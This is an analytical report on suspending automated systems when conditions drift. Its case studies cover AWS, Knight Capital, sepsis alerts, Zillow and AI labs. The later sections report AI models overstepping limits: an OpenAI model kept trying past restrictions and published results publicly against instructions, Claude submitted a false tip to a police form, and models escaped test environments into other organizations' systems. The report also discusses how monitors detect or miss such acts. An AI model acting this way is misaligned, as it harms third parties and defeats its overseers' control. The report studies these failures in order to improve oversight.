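Among the laws and market rules here, only the daytime trading rule makes suspension automatic. Trading is unusually well suited to this because the metric is available immediately and needs no outcome labels, and a needless pause usually delays trading by a few minutes while orders wait. A hospital that suspends a diagnostic program may have to find extra doctors, and it may not know for months whether the program's answers were wrong. This makes it harder to write a fixed threshold into law, but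 a hospital can still set its own.

The trading rule also has the best way to resume a suspended action. A reopening auction produces new evidence about the price before normal trading resumes, much as a trial of supervised restarts would produce new evidence about harm. The 2017 amendment made this evidence a condition of reopening in nearly all cases. Before that, trading could reopen after ten minutes without it. The AWS procedure requires several people to approve restoring an agent but doesn't specify what they should check, so they could restore one whose behaviour is still unsafe.

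The regimes also differ in how easily a supervised organization can loosen its own limit. A trader can't widen a price band, and exchanges need the SEC's approval to do so. Under UL 4600 and the AWS guidance, the organization that wants to keep its system running also chooses the threshold, as with an error-budget policy. The company in the restart example could reduce that conflict of interest by requiring someone outside the team that runs the program to approve any increase in the 5% limit.

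## Incident reports: automation that kept acting after conditions changed

The daytime trading rule in the previous section automatically halts trading in a stock. Few automated systems have a similar rule that suspends their permission to act when a metric changes. In most of the incidents below, a metric moved far from its usual range or staff received a warning, but the software kept acting until people intervened.

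### Healthy servers removed at AWS

On October 19 and 20, 2025, a failure at AWS disrupted many internet services that rely on its data centres in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several automated actions that caused or prolonged the disruption. The one most like the restart program belongs to the Network Load Balancer, which spreads incoming requests over many servers. The load balancer regularly checks its own nodes and the servers behind them. If one fails a check, the software removes it from the *Domain Name System* (DNS), the directory where programs look up a service's address. It can also stop sending traffic to a whole zone of data centres, a form of *failover*.

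These actions are safe if a failed check means faulty equipment and the remaining equipment can carry the load. On the morning of October 20, neither condition held reliably. An earlier failure had left a backlog in the system that sends network settings to new servers, so the load balancer began using some servers before their settings arrived. Checks then failed on healthy equipment, an example of the drift between symptom and fault described in the first section.

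The checks alternated between failure and success, so the software kept removing equipment and putting it back. The extra load from this slowed the checking system, and the late checks triggered failover of whole zones. Customers whose remaining servers couldn't carry the traffic saw more connection errors.

| Pacific time, October 20 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 AM | Connection errors begin |
| 6:21 AM | Delays in sending network settings increase |
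| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects the problem |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers disable automatic failover, which ends the errors |
| 10:36 AM | Network settings arrive at normal speed again |
| 1:50 PM | AWS can launch new servers normally |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers re-enable automatic failover |

Detection took 82 minutes, and suspension took another 164. If engineers had still taken that long to act, an instant alarm would have cut the total delay by only a third. AWS doesn't explain the 164 minutes, but its engineers were dealing with several other faults at the time, and a failed health check normally suggests a problem with the server rather than with the check.

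The fallback was to leave equipment in service whatever the checks found. A zone with a real fault would have kept receiving traffic until someone removed it, but that risk was clearly smaller than the harm from removing healthy servers. The errors stopped at 9:36, but AWS engineers were right to wait until new servers were launching normally before they turned failover back on. Turning it on earlier could have let the same conditions trigger it again.

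Two other automated repairs failed for a related reason. From 7:04 AM, failed health checks caused software to shut down servers used by Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand. AWS was still having trouble launching servers, so Lambda ran short of capacity. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces servers whose login credentials have expired. It began replacements it couldn't finish, which left customers unable to use the affected databases. Engineers stepped in at 6:45 AM to stop the backlog from growing, but the last databases weren't available again until 4:05 AM the next day.

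All three automations depended on AWS being able to launch new servers with working network connections. A drop in one metric, the share of launches that produced such a server, could have been a reason to narrow all three permissions. AWS has instead announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks cause a failover. Such a limit reduces the damage even if nobody has noticed that conditions have changed.

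### A check that was out of date

The outage had begun with a different automated action. DynamoDB, an AWS database service, uses software to update its hundreds of thousands of DNS records so that it can add capacity and avoid failed hardware. A program called the Planner produces plans that list which load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the others can continue if one fails.

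Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last plan applied. Just before midnight on October 19, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list of addresses, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor's check had passed long before, so it then overwrote the main DynamoDB address with its old plan. The second Enactor, which was deleting outdated plans, deleted that one. This left the address record empty, and no Enactor could repair the system.

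From 11:48 PM, programs couldn't make new connections to DynamoDB through the affected address. Engineers identified the DNS fault 50 minutes later and restored all the records by 2:25 AM. Checking again before updating each address, as the proposal for fresh authority checks would require, would have made the error less likely. Ruling it out would require the software to compare the plans and write the new record in one indivisible step, so that nothing could change in between.

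An alarm on failed connections would have come too late to prevent the harm, since one write and one deletion caused it. The Enactor's slowness was an earlier signal. If its check had expired after a set time, the Enactor would have had to stop and compare the plans again. AWS doesn't say how long the delay was, so it is impossible to tell how short the time limit would have had to be.

AWS afterwards disabled both the Planner and the Enactor worldwide, although the failure had occurred in one region. This was reasonable because the same defect could have caused the same failure elsewhere. Before re-enabling them, AWS required engineers to fix the timing defect and add protections against applying incorrect plans. AWS's account doesn't describe the fallback. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, a later news report, states that AWS had not yet fixed the defect. Neither account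 establishes whether the automation is running again.

### Knight Capital's unread warnings

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, used software to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. On August 1, 2012, the software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in detail, in an account that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

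Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that ran the order router. A technician missed one server, which kept an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once activated that function. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter the old function used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it kept sending smaller orders after the original ones had been filled. The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, about 19,000 per order.

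The first signal was a series of 97 emails that an internal system began sending at 8:01 AM, well before the market opened. They named the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. That is plausible, but the SEC's order doesn't include how many similar emails the system sent on ordinary days. If there were many, a rule that stopped trading whenever they arrived would have caused frequent false alarms.

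A much clearer signal came after the market opened at 9:30, when unwanted positions built up in an account for which Knight had set a $2 million limit. Senior staff saw them growing, but the monitoring screen showed no limits and produced no automatic alerts. During heavy trading, its figures were also late and inaccurate. Most importantly, the limit wasn't connected to the router, so exceeding it didn't stop any orders.

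By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. At an even pace, these positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so a $2 million limit that automatically stopped the router could have ended the incident within seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Knight had no procedure for stopping the router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They then rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the harmful old function there too. Disconnecting the router first would have been safer, because it would have stopped the trading whichever version was at fault.

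The SEC's order concerns Knight's controls, not the conditions for restarting the router. It required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review those controls, including how the company linked its financial limits to its trading orders. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### Sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

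The University of Michigan's hospital used software from Epic Systems to warn staff about patients who might have *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was authorized to send alerts without a person reviewing each one first. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many.

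*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the excess to COVID-19, which also causes fever and so had made fever a less specific sign of bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by a co-author of the letter, took the model out of use.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They lined up the records by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case:

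| Week starts, in days from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

A simple forecast band based on these figures would have raised an alarm one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. Over the eight weeks before the first cases, the share averaged 9.0% with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. A three-sigma band fixed at those values would have had an upper limit of 10.3%, which the share passed in the week that began on day 7. The alarm would have come at the end of that week.

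A band on the number of alerts would have detected the change later. Its upper edge would have been 1,047 a day, which the count passed only in the week that began on day 21, when Michigan was pausing the model or about to. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had fewer patients, so the total number of alerts rose less than the number per patient. The exact weeks are uncertain because both metrics were close to their edges for a time. A single hospital's figures would also vary more than the total for 24.

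An alarm would not have shown that the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that the remaining patients were sicker on average. But sicker patients who would have been in hospital anyway can't explain why total alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the additional alerts may have correctly identified patients seriously ill with COVID-19. Even then, staff would have had more alerts to handle at a very busy time, and the hospital's procedures for bacterial sepsis might not have suited those patients.

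Nurses' reports were useful evidence because they reflected the burden of the alerts, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. During the pause, staff had to recognize sepsis without this model. Neither publication reports how well they did so, so we can't tell whether the suspension helped patients. Neither gives conditions for restoring the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals test a model silently before using it in a new setting, and the same kind of test could have preceded restoration.

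### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, a US property website, also bought homes, renovated them and resold them. How much it could safely pay depended on its forecasts of resale prices. The decision to continue the programme depended on evidence about forecast errors, as it would for a licensed action, although the purchases were not strictly licensed actions to the extent that staff approved them individually.

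In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. It lost about $304 million on its home-buying programme because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. On November 2, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the programme. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected, and that growing the programme would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile.

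Large forecast errors for single homes can still cancel out over many homes. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each on average. Suppose its forecast for each home is typically wrong by 8%, or $32,000. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the whole stock is only about $2.7 million. If a market move instead makes every forecast wrong by 8% in the same direction, the error is $224 million. The company should therefore monitor the average error across recent sales, as well as the errors for single homes, and compare that average with a loss it can afford.

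The outcome label here is the resale price, which Zillow learns only after renovating and selling the home. In the third quarter, the company bought about 105 homes a day, so each month of waiting for labels added more than 3,000 homes that a bad forecast could affect. Revised forecasts for unsold homes can serve as a proxy metric, and part of the reported loss depended on such revisions. But if the original forecasting method is at fault, revisions that use it could repeat the error.

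Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, about two weeks before it decided to close the programme, according to the Daily Herald (2021). At the time, the company blamed a renovation backlog and shortages of labour and supplies. It planned to resume buying in the new year and to sell the homes it already owned in the meantime. The pause became permanent, so Zillow never tested whether the programme was ready to resume.

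Barton's explanation is consistent with drift, since the housing market had changed quickly, but also with an estimate of forecast error that was too low from the start. A frozen band based on the error originally assumed could reveal either problem, but a rolling band could miss the second.

### Persistent models at OpenAI

In the cases so far, either the surroundings or the software's installation changed, but at OpenAI the model itself was new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Evidence from tests of shorter runs therefore didn't apply to it.

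In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it also published them in a public code repository. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed such behaviour. Its controls mostly checked one action at a time, so a series of actions that each looked acceptable could still lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused internal use after several incidents of this kind, but it doesn't give the dates of the first incident or the pause, so the time between them is unknown. It also doesn't describe the fallback, though staff could presumably do the work themselves or use earlier models.

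Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The user then examines the session and decides whether to continue, so work can resume after a false alarm. However, this means the person who wants the task finished also decides whether continuing is safe.

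OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it doesn't publish the numbers. Because the replay used the kinds of failures that had inspired the safeguards, it provides less evidence about new kinds. OpenAI also observed no serious circumvention in several weeks of monitored use after restoration, which is more useful evidence. The terms of restoration were still stricter than in most of the other cases, because they included new evidence about the system and limited its scope.

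### The time between an act and its discovery at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes unwanted actions by the company's Claude models on outside websites and servers. The example with the clearest dates is a false tip about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and claimed to have seen someone who matched a description.

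The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. The original permission was therefore too broad. Pages were selected at random from the start, so the model could reach a real police form without any drift.

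Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, according to the police statement. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the incidents in its report minimal, while the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both views can be reasonable, since the harm was small partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control.

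Discovery took so long because nobody had been looking for this kind of act. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained access to another organization's systems. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch of records that the review had missed, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). Anthropic later extended the search to tests that used real websites.

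Control-chart calculations of detection delay assume that the software reads each observation as it arrives. Here the records existed, but until someone examined them, a more sensitive detector would have made no difference.

Accounts of the suspension differ slightly. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese press report, states that Anthropic has stopped internet access in all internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* describes restrictions on some types of access during testing. In both accounts, the fallback is to test models with less internet access. Confirming that the safeguards work is a sensible condition for restoring access, but neither account gives a numerical standard for it.

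### Which cases a drift alarm could have caught

A drift alarm can prevent harm if a change lasts, produces enough observations and does most of its damage after the first of them. The incidents differ greatly in this respect:

| Case | First available signal | Time from signal to suspension | Could a drift alarm have reduced the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS failover | Failed checks on healthy servers | About 4 hours | Yes |
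| AWS address updates | One unusually slow program | Suspended only after the harm | No, but an expiry time on the check might have |
| Knight Capital | Emails before the market opened | About 2 hours 15 minutes | Yes, if it had stopped the router automatically |
| Sepsis alerts | Rising share of patients with alerts | One to two weeks | Probably |
| Zillow | Errors in resale forecasts | Unknown | Probably, but late labels would have slowed it |
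| OpenAI's long-running model | Repeated attempts after a restriction | Unknown | Possibly, by comparison with earlier models |
| Anthropic's false tip | The record of the act itself | 72 days until discovery | No |

Knight's failure was sudden, but it lasted 45 minutes and produced a huge number of observations. Any reasonable chart of trades per customer order would have raised an alarm almost at once.

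The AWS address failure gave no such opportunity, because a single deletion caused the damage. For such faults, companies need checks inside the action and limits on how much one action can change.

Acts like the false tip are even harder to monitor statistically. Suppose serious acts occur at the rate found in Anthropic's first review, three in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. A company that inspects a random 1% of runs has a 1% chance of finding any particular act. To show with 95% confidence that a repaired system was below this rate, it would need about 141,000 runs without an incident. Random sampling works well for the restart program because harm is common enough to measure. For very rare acts, searching every record for specific warning signs and blocking dangerous actions in advance is more practical, for example by preventing a test from submitting forms to real websites.

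### What published incidents leave out

All these cases became public because something went wrong and someone noticed. AWS's failover has presumably removed faulty servers on many other days, but its summary doesn't include those successes. InfoQ quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who put availability in the affected region at 99.84% over one year and 99.95% over five. That is about 14 hours of outage in the last year and 8 in the other four years combined. These figures give context for the outage, but they don't show how much the automation contributed to the region's high availability.

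Small failures are also less likely to appear in incident reports. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after software used test data to produce real price quotes. Knight fixed that problem but didn't consider more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders. The SEC described the episode in its order about Knight's much larger loss ten months later. If Knight had responded to the first loss by linking its limits to its trading systems, the second loss might not have happened, and the SEC might not have issued the order that describes the first.

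*Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue from the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR reports that none involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence. But a case in which an agent erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence of how often they occur.

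Most of the accounts also come from organizations with an interest in how readers judge them. AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own reports, and people involved in Michigan's decision helped write about it. They know details that outsiders don't, but they choose which ones to publish.

Reporting rules can also change the number of known incidents. According to Ghaffary, the US government announced on October 9, 2026 that it was requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. If companies comply, published cases could increase even if their systems behave no worse than before. Anyone who tracks incident counts over time should treat this as a change in the metric's definition.
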